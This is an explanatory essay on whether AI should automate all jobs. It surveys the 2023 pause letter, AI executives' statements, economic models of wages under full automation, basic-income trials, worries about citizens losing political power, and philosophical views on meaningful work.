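# Should AI automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones?

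## What did the letter ask, and what do AI developers want?

The best-known wording of the question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, comes from an open letter of March 2023. People have worried about machines taking jobs since the start of the Industrial Revolution. The worry took a new form in the 2020s, when companies began to sell AI systems that write, program and converse, and some of the people running those companies said they expected, or even wanted, a future in which nobody needs to work.

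### The letter and its early critics

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

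"Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" is the second of four questions in the letter, all of which begin with "Should". The others concern machines that flood the public with propaganda, nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity, and the loss of control of civilisation. Nobody is likely to say yes to those, so the expected answer on jobs is also no, but the institute gave no argument for it. Elsewhere in the letter, it cited in a footnote a study of how language models might affect the labour market, and called for well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Such institutions would help people live with the consequences, but they are not a reason to avoid them. The institute did insist that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which even someone who would love to see the end of jobs could accept.

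One early reply came on 31 March 2023 from four researchers whose work the institute had cited. They had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, and they replied through DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reprinted longer passages, in which they listed "worker exploitation and massive data theft" first among the dangers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. So for these critics, asking about all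 future jobs draws attention away from how companies treat workers today. They shared the letter's objection to leaving decisions to the developers and took it further, writing that the race to build larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

The economist Avi Goldfarb made a different complaint in *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, a lecture built around the letter's four questions. He put the jobs sentence on one slide and "Wrong question!" on the next. He drew on a 1967 observation by William Baumol. Industries that become very productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and spending moves towards whatever is essential and hard to improve. If some work of that sort always remains, people will have jobs doing it. In a 2024 journal article of the same name, Goldfarb concluded that economic models leave "no ambiguity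 on whether there will be jobs" but a great deal about inequality.

Baumol's point settles the matter only if some essential work stays hard for machines, and the letter's question rests on the assumption that none will. Goldfarb may well be right to reject that assumption, but anyone who accepts it still needs an answer.

### Jobs, tasks and unpaid work

Full automation means a state in which machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. The economist Betsey Stevenson argued in a keynote address, summarised in the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026), that people should ask whether AI can do a human's work for less than the human would accept, not just whether it can do the work. Someone who loves a job may do it for very little, so a machine would have to be very cheap to undercut them, though anyone with rent to pay is limited in how little they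 can accept.

A task is one piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks that earns someone a wage. Machines mostly take over tasks rather than whole jobs. In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that machines could take over at least 30% of the tasks in 60% of occupations, but all of the tasks in fewer than 5%. What happens to a job depends on the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, but the inventory clerk's job became easier to enter and worse paid, while the accounting clerk's became harder to enter and better paid.

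Augmentation means using AI to make a worker's skill more productive or valuable instead of replacing the worker. It is often friendlier to workers than automation, but much depends on which skill the worker has. One of Goldfarb's slides reads, "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." For example, a program that writes good prose helps people who write badly, but it takes away part of what a professional writer sells.

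People also do unpaid work. Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, recalls that in the 1970s women stopped sewing clothes and baking from scratch, took paid jobs, and bought clothes and baked goods instead. Measured employment rose, but some of the rise was work that had previously gone uncounted because it was unpaid. Men, by contrast, spend fewer hours in employment than they did in the 1960s, but more hours working once childcare and housework are included. Without jobs, there would still be children to raise and parents to look after, and people could go on doing this themselves if they wanted to.

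The letter's sentence raises three questions. Can machines do all jobs at a competitive price? If they did, would everyone have enough to live on? And if everyone had enough, would that be a good way to live? Stevenson insists on separating the question about income from the one about how people would spend their time, and reports a survey that shows why the distinction matters. In September 2017 the University of Chicago's business school polled 41 leading economists. None disagreed that robots and AI would probably bring gains large enough to compensate the workers who lost out. They were divided on whether the same machines would leave many more people unemployed for long periods: 44% agreed, 26% disagreed and 31% were uncertain. Stevenson also points out that economists are much less confident that the winners *would* compensate the losers than that they could.

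### A century of forecasts

John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. He expected "technological unemployment" to be temporary and worried more about leisure. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly "failed disastrously" at it, and that no people could look forward to an age of abundance "without a dread". Working hours have since fallen, but they are still far above fifteen a week.

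The fear came back in the 1960s. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income (Deming, Ong and Summers 2024). In the 2010s the fear was of robots and machine learning. In *Rise of the Robots*, Martin Ford warned that the new industries would employ few people, and optimists replied that workers could retrain, often as programmers. Skidelsky complained in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* that this debate ignored the possibility of working less.

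Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, has weakened the case for the advice about programming. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. He thinks the break with the past extends beyond programming. Farm workers could move to factories because threshing machines were no use there, he argues, but an AI with general mental abilities would also be good at the new jobs.

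### What the developers say

The startup Mechanize gives the plainest yes to the letter's question. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company on 17 April 2025, saying its products would "enable the full automation of the economy", and they made no exception for jobs that people like. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The founders wanted these to cover the parts of a job that AI models then handled badly, such as long assignments with no clear measure of success, working with others, and changing plans after an interruption. They put their market at the total of all wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They expect full automation to bring "vast abundance" and a much higher standard of living, and they want it "as soon as possible", but they do not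 explain how people who had lost their wages would get a share of the gains.

Musk signed the letter, but later that year he told Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would bring a "universal high income". In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington, "My prediction is that work will be optional," as Fortune (2025) reported. He compared having a job to playing sport or a video game, or to growing vegetables instead of buying them. He said, "I don't know what long term is," and then suggested a timeline of 10 or 20 years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*.

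By September 2026 Musk was describing, in an interview, a future in which robots do the childcare, the teaching and the care of elderly parents, and he doubted whether money would matter. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, notes that Musk has made such predictions for years and kept moving the date back. Days after that interview, he was more moderate at the White House: "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, describes the example he gave there, the rooms full of clerks who did calculations by hand before electronic computers. The example is hard to reconcile with the future he had described, because those clerks could find other work, and if robots can teach and raise children it is hard to think what other work there would be. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December he was talking about universal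 high income again, as Hu (2026), in *马斯克：超级智能和人形机器人技术，或将带来“全民高收入”*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Musk always presents this as a prediction, but he has a financial interest in it. He told the same shareholders that humanoid robots would in the long run bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, and his pay package includes a target of a million of them. He has said much less about how the high income would reach people. He also assigns teaching and looking after children to the robots without comment, though many people would count these among the most fulfilling jobs.

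Other industry figures deny that jobs will run out. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has consistently predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has attacked the story of mass job loss. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes both positions and sets out the reasoning for this side. New technologies have so far created new tasks for people, and when something gets cheaper, customers often want so much more of it that the total amount of work grows. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, expects cheap code to lead to far more software, and so to more security problems and more people to deal with them.

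Smith thinks this is probably right for now, but he is less sure what happens if AI becomes better than people at everything. People would then have to rely on comparative advantage alone to sell their work. This is the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work where its disadvantage is smallest. Smith expects comparative advantage to be worth less to people as data centres compete with them for land and energy.

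Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has shifted from something like Musk's position towards Huang's. In 2014 he warned of "a new idle class" and considered universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work or look for work. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero". By 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", though he said those things might not look like real jobs to people now.

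Altman came back to this in October 2025, when he imagined how a farmer of fifty years ago, who grew food that kept people alive, would see the jobs that the internet has created since. eWeek reported the remark in *Sam Altman* (Shein, 2025), under a headline that misleadingly makes him seem to dismiss today's jobs as "not real work". He said that people today might likewise see the jobs of the future as a game played for entertainment. He was willing to bet on human drives, and that people would still find plenty of meaning in their lives. This is close to Musk's example of the vegetable garden, except that Altman calls such activity a job while Musk calls it optional, so the practical difference is whether anyone pays for it.

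*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plans on 8 June 2026. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything entirely "is not the future we want", because it would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They said people should keep setting the direction, and that a key long-term role for them would be "deciding what is worth doing". Their answer to the letter's question sounds like a no, and its vocabulary is almost the same as the letter's.

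Altman and Pachocki name no job that they would leave alone, so OpenAI could decline to automate everything and still automate nearly everything. Its mission remains to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". The first of the three company goals in the June statement is an automated AI researcher, even though research is probably one of the better examples of a fulfilling job. The two men expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They justify this on safety grounds, because they do not think researchers can solve the hard problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, fast enough without help from AI. They also promise to keep the automated researcher "steerable, accountable, and connected to people".

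Smith, writing shortly before the June statement (apparently in May 2026), thought public relations partly explained a similar change of tone in Altman's remarks. Polls showed Americans turning against AI, politicians had begun to notice, and people were openly discussing nationalising the large laboratories. This gave the industry good reason to stop telling voters that it would put them "on welfare forever". Smith also mentions a theory that OpenAI wanted to look like the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic, which seemed to have overtaken it in revenue and market value.

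He welcomed the new message anyway. He argued that if AI researchers keep saying their technology helps workers, they may start to believe it, or at least think about how to make it true, and their work may shift towards tools that give people new abilities rather than copy what people already do. He offers no evidence that what researchers say changes what they build, so his argument is best treated as a hope. He has little faith that society can steer AI towards helping workers, the more direct method Acemoglu favours, because he does not believe anyone can dictate a technology's economic value before it exists.

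Amodei has stayed with the older message. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the 2026 essay he repeats the figure, while agreeing that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He expects a worse upheaval than past ones for several reasons, including AI's speed and the breadth of its abilities. He adds that AI seems to progress from weaker to stronger performance across many kinds of work at once, so it may hurt people of lower ability in every occupation, and retraining would do little for them. He also argues that when machines did most of a job in the past, people did the rest and could produce much more, whereas AI companies look for the tasks their models still can't do and train the next model on them.

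He also considers the standard replies. Humans may keep physical work for a while, but he expects AI to speed up robotics. Comparative advantage may not keep people employed once AIs are thousands of times more productive, because even the slight trouble of dealing with a human could outweigh the benefit of the trade. He is least certain about work that needs a human touch, though he mentions that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people looking after her. He proposes several measures, including better data on job losses and higher taxes on the very rich, but he thinks they can only delay the problem because he expects AI to be able to do every kind of work eventually.

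He is fairly hopeful that such a life could be a good one, though he discusses the question only briefly. He writes that purpose does not require being the best in the world at anything, and that people can find it in stories and projects they love. Society would have to "break the link" between producing economic value and having a sense of worth. His phrase "we simply need to" understates how hard that would be, though he concedes that society may handle the change badly.

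Amodei never says in the essay that he wants machines to do every job. He treats it as something that is coming and that people should prepare for. Smith finds that reasonable if AI progress is as inevitable as the tides. But he suspects that most people see it as something society can choose whether to do, and that they hear a threat when the head of an AI company talks this way. The people who drafted the 2023 letter evidently saw it as a choice too, since they cared who made it.

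## How would people live, and keep political power, without wages?

The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, want full automation soon and expect it to sharply reduce wages. In *Life after work* (2025), they write that pay could fall below the minimum a person needs to stay alive. They still expect most people to become far richer, because wages are only one source of income.

### Why pay could fall while output soars

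Suppose a firm pays a clerk $20 an hour, and then a machine can do an hour of the same work just as well for $2. No employer will now pay the clerk more than $2 an hour for that work. The $20 that used to buy one hour of clerking now buys ten, so output can rise tenfold while the pay for an hour's work falls by 90%. In the past, the clerk could move to a job that machines were bad at. Under full automation there is no such job, so a similar limit on pay applies in every job. Prices would fall too, which would help, but rents might not, since machines cannot make more land.

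Comparative advantage means there is always some wage at which hiring people makes sense, but the cost of machines still caps that wage, and the cap may be too low to live on. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and can produce either 100 reports or 20 meals in that time, while a person can produce one report or two meals. Cooking a meal means forgoing five reports if the machine does it, but only half a report if a person does. So people should cook, and somebody will gain by hiring them. But a machine-made meal costs ten cents, so a cook who makes two an hour can earn at most twenty cents an hour.

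### What the wage models assume

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for working rather than for owning capital. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing two economists in 2026, put it at about 60%. In the main models of full automation, the labour share falls towards zero, but the models differ on what happens to wages.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. As computing improves, machines take over tasks higher in the ranking. The economy needs all the tasks, so the ones machines cannot yet do limit how much it can produce, and people who do them can charge a lot.

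The long-run effect on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of capital earns. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, but wages keep rising only if investment keeps up with automation, because otherwise too many workers crowd into too few tasks.

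Wages would start to fall before machines could do everything. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. Korinek and Suh also simulate a world that reaches full automation in 20 years, where output ends up growing by 18% a year. Their starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4 units, which falls to 0.5, little more than a third of workers' original pay. Wages can recover if AI also speeds up research. If land or minerals run short, the outlook for wages is worse, even if there are always tasks left for people to do.

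In the basic version of this model, nobody goes hungry because a single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. It gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. Real households, however, own very different amounts of capital.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that enough computing power can reproduce any kind of work and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of in order to grow, such as producing energy or moving goods, from supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality. In his model, machines end up working on every bottleneck task, though people may do some of that work alongside them. No bottleneck task stays exclusively human, even where people have a comparative advantage, because the supply of people is fixed and an essential task that only they did would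 limit the growth of the whole economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays too little to justify the computing power.

A person's wage can then be no higher than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This is the $2 rule again, and it explains why the labour share tends to zero. The brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54.

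Workers could still earn a decent wage from a near-zero share of income if total income were large enough. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, although Fortune (2026) called his ceiling on wages a low one. If wages fell below their earlier level, workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. His proof assumes that the economy before AGI had no computers and that labour was its only input. Real workers in such a zone would also want land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, although he expects AI to make these inputs more plentiful.

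The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's model, the final wage of 0.5 is the same as what people would earn with no machines. It looks like a collapse because the model starts with workers who already have a lot of capital to work with, as workers in rich countries do.

Automation also needs investment, which is partly funded by workers' savings, so it could run short of money if wages fall too fast. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income earned by machines and other capital can pay for further automation without workers' savings. An economy can reach breakaway while people still do some essential tasks. A further step of automation can even reduce output and still strengthen breakaway, because it shifts income from workers to the owners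 of machines.

Labour income can survive breakaway if AI makes people productive enough at the tasks they keep. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job needs a person as long as at least one of its core tasks does. If machines can do 90% of tasks, spread at random, a job with ten core tasks still has about a 65% chance of needing a person, but at 99% the chance is only about 10%. Average pay in the surviving jobs might hold up or even rise, but that would not help people who no longer have one. All of this is theoretical and assumes fixed saving rates, so it cannot show how close breakaway is.

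### Paid work that might survive

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some paid tasks could remain even if machines were better at everything. The first is comparative advantage, which he calls a general equilibrium limit, though he agrees that it guarantees people work but not a wage they can live on. The second is that people sometimes prefer a human. Chess is still hugely popular, even though computers have been beating world champions since 1997, because spectators care that a human is playing. A dying patient may also want company from someone who can feel for them. The third reason is moral, since many people think a human ought to sentence a criminal, however well a machine could do it.

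Susskind does not think these limits are secure, because tastes change and anyone who cares even partly about results may come to accept a machine judge that is far better than a human one. The only exceptions are people who think a human must decide whatever the consequences. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough work for people could keep wages growing, but that society would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

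The strongest case for preference is *What will be scarce?* by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Like Goldfarb, Imas starts from how spending shifted to other things once farming became productive. He expects it to shift next to what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of the product, as in nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft. A doctor might leave everything to AI except telling the patient the diagnosis, and still have a job if patients will pay for that. Relational work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

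In an experiment with art prints, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and an AI-made print by 21%. That is some evidence that people value human origin, but it is weak evidence about a nurse's wages. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected data on which jobs customers would pay extra to keep human.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, gave the best reply in the same interview. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. AI would presumably invent new products even faster. Imas grants that the labour share may fall, and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial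 part of rich economies.

Amodei doubts that jobs relying on the human touch could employ nearly everyone, since many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist. Patel argues that people would spend some of their income on machine-made goods, and that this money would not automatically come back as wages because a factory run by machines doesn't need a barista's work. Baristas would depend on customers with other income, which for most people would have to come from assets they own or from the government.

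### Life on capital and transfers

*Life after work* supplies part of the plan missing from Mechanize's launch announcement. Barnett and colleagues expect people to live on investments, rent and government payments. They call a tenfold rise in GDP "a very conservative estimate" of what full automation would bring. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

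Ten times current federal revenue would be enough to pay every adult in the United States $150,000 a year. There are about 270 million adults, so the payments would total roughly $40 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, and ten times that is $52 trillion. The remaining $12 trillion would be about twice what the government now spends on everything except Social Security.

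It is doubtful that tax revenue would grow in proportion to GDP. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and most of that is tax on wages. If wages collapsed, so would this revenue, even if GDP were ten times as high. To replace it, Congress would have to tax capital, computing power or consumption far more heavily, and some very rich owners would object. Barnett and colleagues do not propose a tax that would replace the lost revenue.

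They offer Qatar as a glimpse of the future, with AI systems in the place of its migrants and all of humanity in the place of its citizens. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce. Citizens make up the other 6% and can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. But Qatar's wealth comes largely from natural gas, and citizens receive so much of it because the state treats them as the people it exists for. The migrants live there too and get very little. Someone in a poor country who owns no shares, and whose government has no AI companies to tax, would be less like a Qatari citizen than like a migrant whom Qatar no longer needed. Even Qatar's citizens lack political power, since the emir rules and they cannot vote him out.

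Barnett and colleagues admit that people with almost no capital "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They think the risk is small for citizens of high-income democracies, but fewer than one person in five lives in a high-income country, democratic or not. Imas is also more worried about developing countries, because many have built their economies on making goods for rich ones. If machines in rich countries made those goods, poorer countries would lose that income, and no American or European welfare programme would replace it.

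### Universal basic income

The usual proposal for sharing the gains is universal basic income (UBI). Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or more than 60% of federal revenue in 2025. The net cost would be lower, because the payment could replace some benefits and richer people would return much of it in tax. But $12,000 a year is below the official poverty line for a single adult. An economy ten times the size could pay much more if the government could tax it.

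The years before that may be harder. Patel asked about a period in which AI replaces many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely to last. Imas was more worried that people would gradually move into worse-paid work without causing the sort of emergency that makes governments act. American telephone operators went through something like this between 1920 and 1940.

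Sam Altman has said that the loss of "traditional jobs" could make a basic income necessary, CBS News reported. His company, OpenAI, gave $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments for a large trial of the idea, through the research organisation OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Two non-profits in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The payment was not universal, because all participants had low incomes and were between 21 and 40 when they joined. The $1,000 payments raised the average household's income by about 40%.

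The recipients worked one to two hours less a week, according to the January 2026 revision of Vivalt and colleagues' paper. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives an average of 1.3 hours. The share of recipients in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, and they earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

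Some people made much larger changes than the average. One father halved his 50-hour work week and spent the time fishing, gardening and fixing cars with his four-year-old son. Another man gave up a 72-hour week and mostly played a video game, which he said was good.

These results matter for the welfare debate because they show that a substantial payment causes a modest drop in work, but they are much weaker evidence about a world without jobs. Employment rose in both groups during the trial as the economy recovered from the pandemic. By the end, 72% of recipients had a job, against 74% of the control group, so for most recipients the money supplemented wages. They also knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. And a thousand people spread over two states cannot change local rents or how their neighbours view people who do not work.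 To learn how people live without wages, researchers would need to study a place where nobody can earn one.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

A basic income also leaves people dependent on whoever pays it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did that work and produced the revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, and ordinary people could gradually lose their influence without a coup or robot uprising. *The Intelligence Curse*, published the same year by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument. Its title refers to the "resource curse", in which some states that live on oil or minerals neglect their people because they can do without their work and taxes.

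Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". A strike would then threaten nobody, and after breakaway the economy would not need people's savings either. Amodei thinks democracy depends on the population being necessary to the economy, and he worries that its "implicit social contract" may stop working if people are no longer needed.

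Barnett and colleagues reply that social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. As countries grew richer, almost all of them gave more to people whose work they needed least, such as the old and the disabled. They also argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income tax long ago if they could simply block redistribution.

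Pensioners do show that people can live well on state support without working. But they can vote, they have children in work, and almost every worker hopes to become one. Welfare spending grew over a century in which governments and employers also needed a large, healthy and educated workforce, so it may have grown because rich societies are generous or because workers had the power to demand it. Full automation would remove that power but leave the wealth, and no country has tried this yet.

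Oil states are the closest existing examples of societies where people live without depending on wages. Qatar pays its citizens well but gives them little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can last if people build them before the money arrives. The wage models can't settle whether people would keep political power because they leave out politics, as Imas admitted to Patel about his own and Trammell's.

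Barnett and colleagues also cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on voters and that wealthy donors cannot reliably buy elections or laws. Most of that evidence comes from a time when fortunes were smaller. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth at its height was about 2% of US GDP, or about $600 billion today, and that Musk had passed that amount by early 2026. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes well into the trillions.

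## Would people lose something that income and leisure cannot replace?

If machines did all the work and everyone had a good income for life, people might still miss their jobs. Meaningful work, which people value for more than its pay, can offer excellence, social contribution, community and recognition, according to the political philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016). They argued that how these goods are distributed is a matter of justice, partly because most people have to work for a living and so have little chance to find them elsewhere. A secure income would give people more chance to find them outside work.

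### Excellence, community and recognition

Excellence is probably the easiest of the four to have without a job. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but accepts the rule about clubs because there would be no golf without it. A robot that putts perfectly takes nothing away from the golfer, since nobody needed the ball in the hole. Suits thought that in a utopia with nothing useful left to do, people would play games. The philosopher John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) builds on this idea and defends a future of games and chosen challenges, many of them in virtual worlds.

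Some kinds of excellence seem to depend on a real need. A surgeon who operated only on simulated patients could become very skilled, but would never have to stay calm while somebody's life was at risk. Bernard Suits raises a related problem at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the title character imagines people in utopia who discover that they have only been playing games and conclude that their lives are worthless.

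Many people go to work partly for the company of others. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Of the 6,224 whom Jacobs classified by what they valued most in a job, 33% chiefly valued purpose, learning or contribution, 26% pay and benefits, 23% community, and 17% status. These shares were similar for rich and poor people, and for office and manual workers.

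People also find company in clubs, families and neighbours, and with more free time they could see more of them. Unemployment is lonely today partly because most other people are at work, which would not be true if nobody had a job. But a workplace brings people together without any effort on their part, and other sources of company may not replace it. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who linked "deaths of despair" in the United States to the loss of working-class jobs and of the marriages and communities that had depended on them. Those communities lost wages as well as jobs, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage money could have prevented.

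Recognition depends heavily on what other people are doing. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa writes that people who lose their jobs for good come to see themselves as "freeloaders". That shame depends on most people working, so it might fade if nobody did. The status-driven workers in the survey were also the most willing to give up their jobs for money, and half of them would have left for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary or less. But 55% of the group said they would then start a business, look for another job or do something similar. They seem to want to compete, and under full automation they would have to do so in sport, art or politics.

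### Contribution when a machine could do the job

It is harder to see how people would contribute. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, whose work Scripter discusses, argue that jobs give people a platform for contributing, as when a hospital lets a nurse do far more good than she could alone. A hospital could take volunteers, and Danaher points out that people already contribute to society in their spare time. But volunteers contribute only if somebody needs their help. If a machine could do all of the nursing better, a volunteer could offer patients little except company.

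The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this much further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In what he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work. In deep redundancy, they also have no practical reason to do anything else, because technology can keep them fit, choose their furniture and perhaps bring up their children better than they can. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, Danaher (2017) similarly worried that the machines that end work are unlikely to stay "confined to the economic sphere", but he thought people could contain the threat by changing how they relate to technology. Bostrom is fairly hopeful too. He thinks pleasure, absorbing experience and activities that people do for their own sake would remain, as would some purposes that require a particular person. For example, a man who promises his dying brother that he will finish the brother's boat himself can't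 keep that promise by having a robot do it.

A job may lose some of its meaning before a machine takes it over. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who care about producing something useful and about the difference their own work makes. In this model, a machine that could do the task weakens the second source of meaning but not the first, even if nobody uses the machine.

A worker can lose her job this way. Suppose she will take a job only if its pay and meaning together are worth at least $40 an hour to her, because she could get that much elsewhere. If the meaning is worth $10 an hour to her, a firm can hire her for $30, which is less than the $35 an hour a machine would cost. Then she learns what the machine can do, and the meaning falls to $2. The firm would now have to pay her $38, so it buys the machine instead, even though the machine has become neither cheaper nor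 better.

This can be profitable for the machine's developer and still cause an overall loss. If the machine costs $35 an hour to run, the developer can charge just under $38 and make nearly $3. The firm pays nearly $8 more than before for the same work. The worker gets her $40 elsewhere, so the combined loss is about $5 an hour. Gans calls this effect a "meaning externality". He notes that a developer may gain by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because this makes human work less attractive. If a contract had fixed the worker's pay at $33, she would have borne the first $3 of the lost meaning herself.

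People's willingness to accept lower pay for a job they love may not protect that job from automation. In Gans's model, developers may even prefer to automate the more meaningful and worse-paid of two tasks, because destroying its meaning raises the price they can charge.

It is unclear how much meaning people lose in this way. Jacobs found that workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income. Each standard deviation of perceived threat was associated with a reduction of two to four percentage points of salary, and the reduction was larger among people who worked for purpose or company than among those who worked for pay. Gans's model would predict this, but there are simpler explanations. Gloomy people may both expect automation and dislike their jobs, and people who expect to lose their job anyway have good reason to accept a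 lower offer. The model also assumes that the worker has an alternative to her current job, which under full automation would be whatever life she could lead without one.

A common reply, which Amodei makes, is that people find purpose even though hardly anyone is the best at anything. A village doctor knows there are better doctors, but they are busy with other patients, and if she retired, somebody would wait longer for treatment. If anyone could run another copy of a better machine doctor for a few cents, the village would lose very little when she retired. The reply is therefore convincing about pride in a skill, but less convincing about contributing to other people's lives. Those contributions are most secure where people care who is helping them, as when a child wants her own father to read to her.

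### Do people want jobs only because they need them?

Perhaps people would not miss work if they had not grown up needing it. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2018 that the desire for work is an "adaptive preference", meaning one that people form to fit the limited choices open to them. If people need jobs to eat and be respected, they will come to want jobs. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, suggests that people may find meaning in whatever takes up most of their time, which is now work but could be something else.

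Danaher adds that jobs are often bad for the people who do them. They put people under bosses and leave them little control over their own time, so he expects many to find better things to do.

A desire can be good even if circumstances produced it. People often love their home town because they grew up there, and few would call that a mistake. But Cholbi's argument does weaken any case for jobs that relies on how strongly people say they want them.

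Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning could change, but argues that this is little comfort to people whose sense of meaning already depends on their work. He gives the example of truck drivers replaced more or less suddenly by self-driving trucks. For some of them, life on the road is part of who they are. Even if excellent hobbies are available, a man of 55 who has built his life around driving may lack the skills for them or not care about them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. The faster and wider the change, the harder it is to adapt, because drivers can't move to similar jobs if those have gone too.

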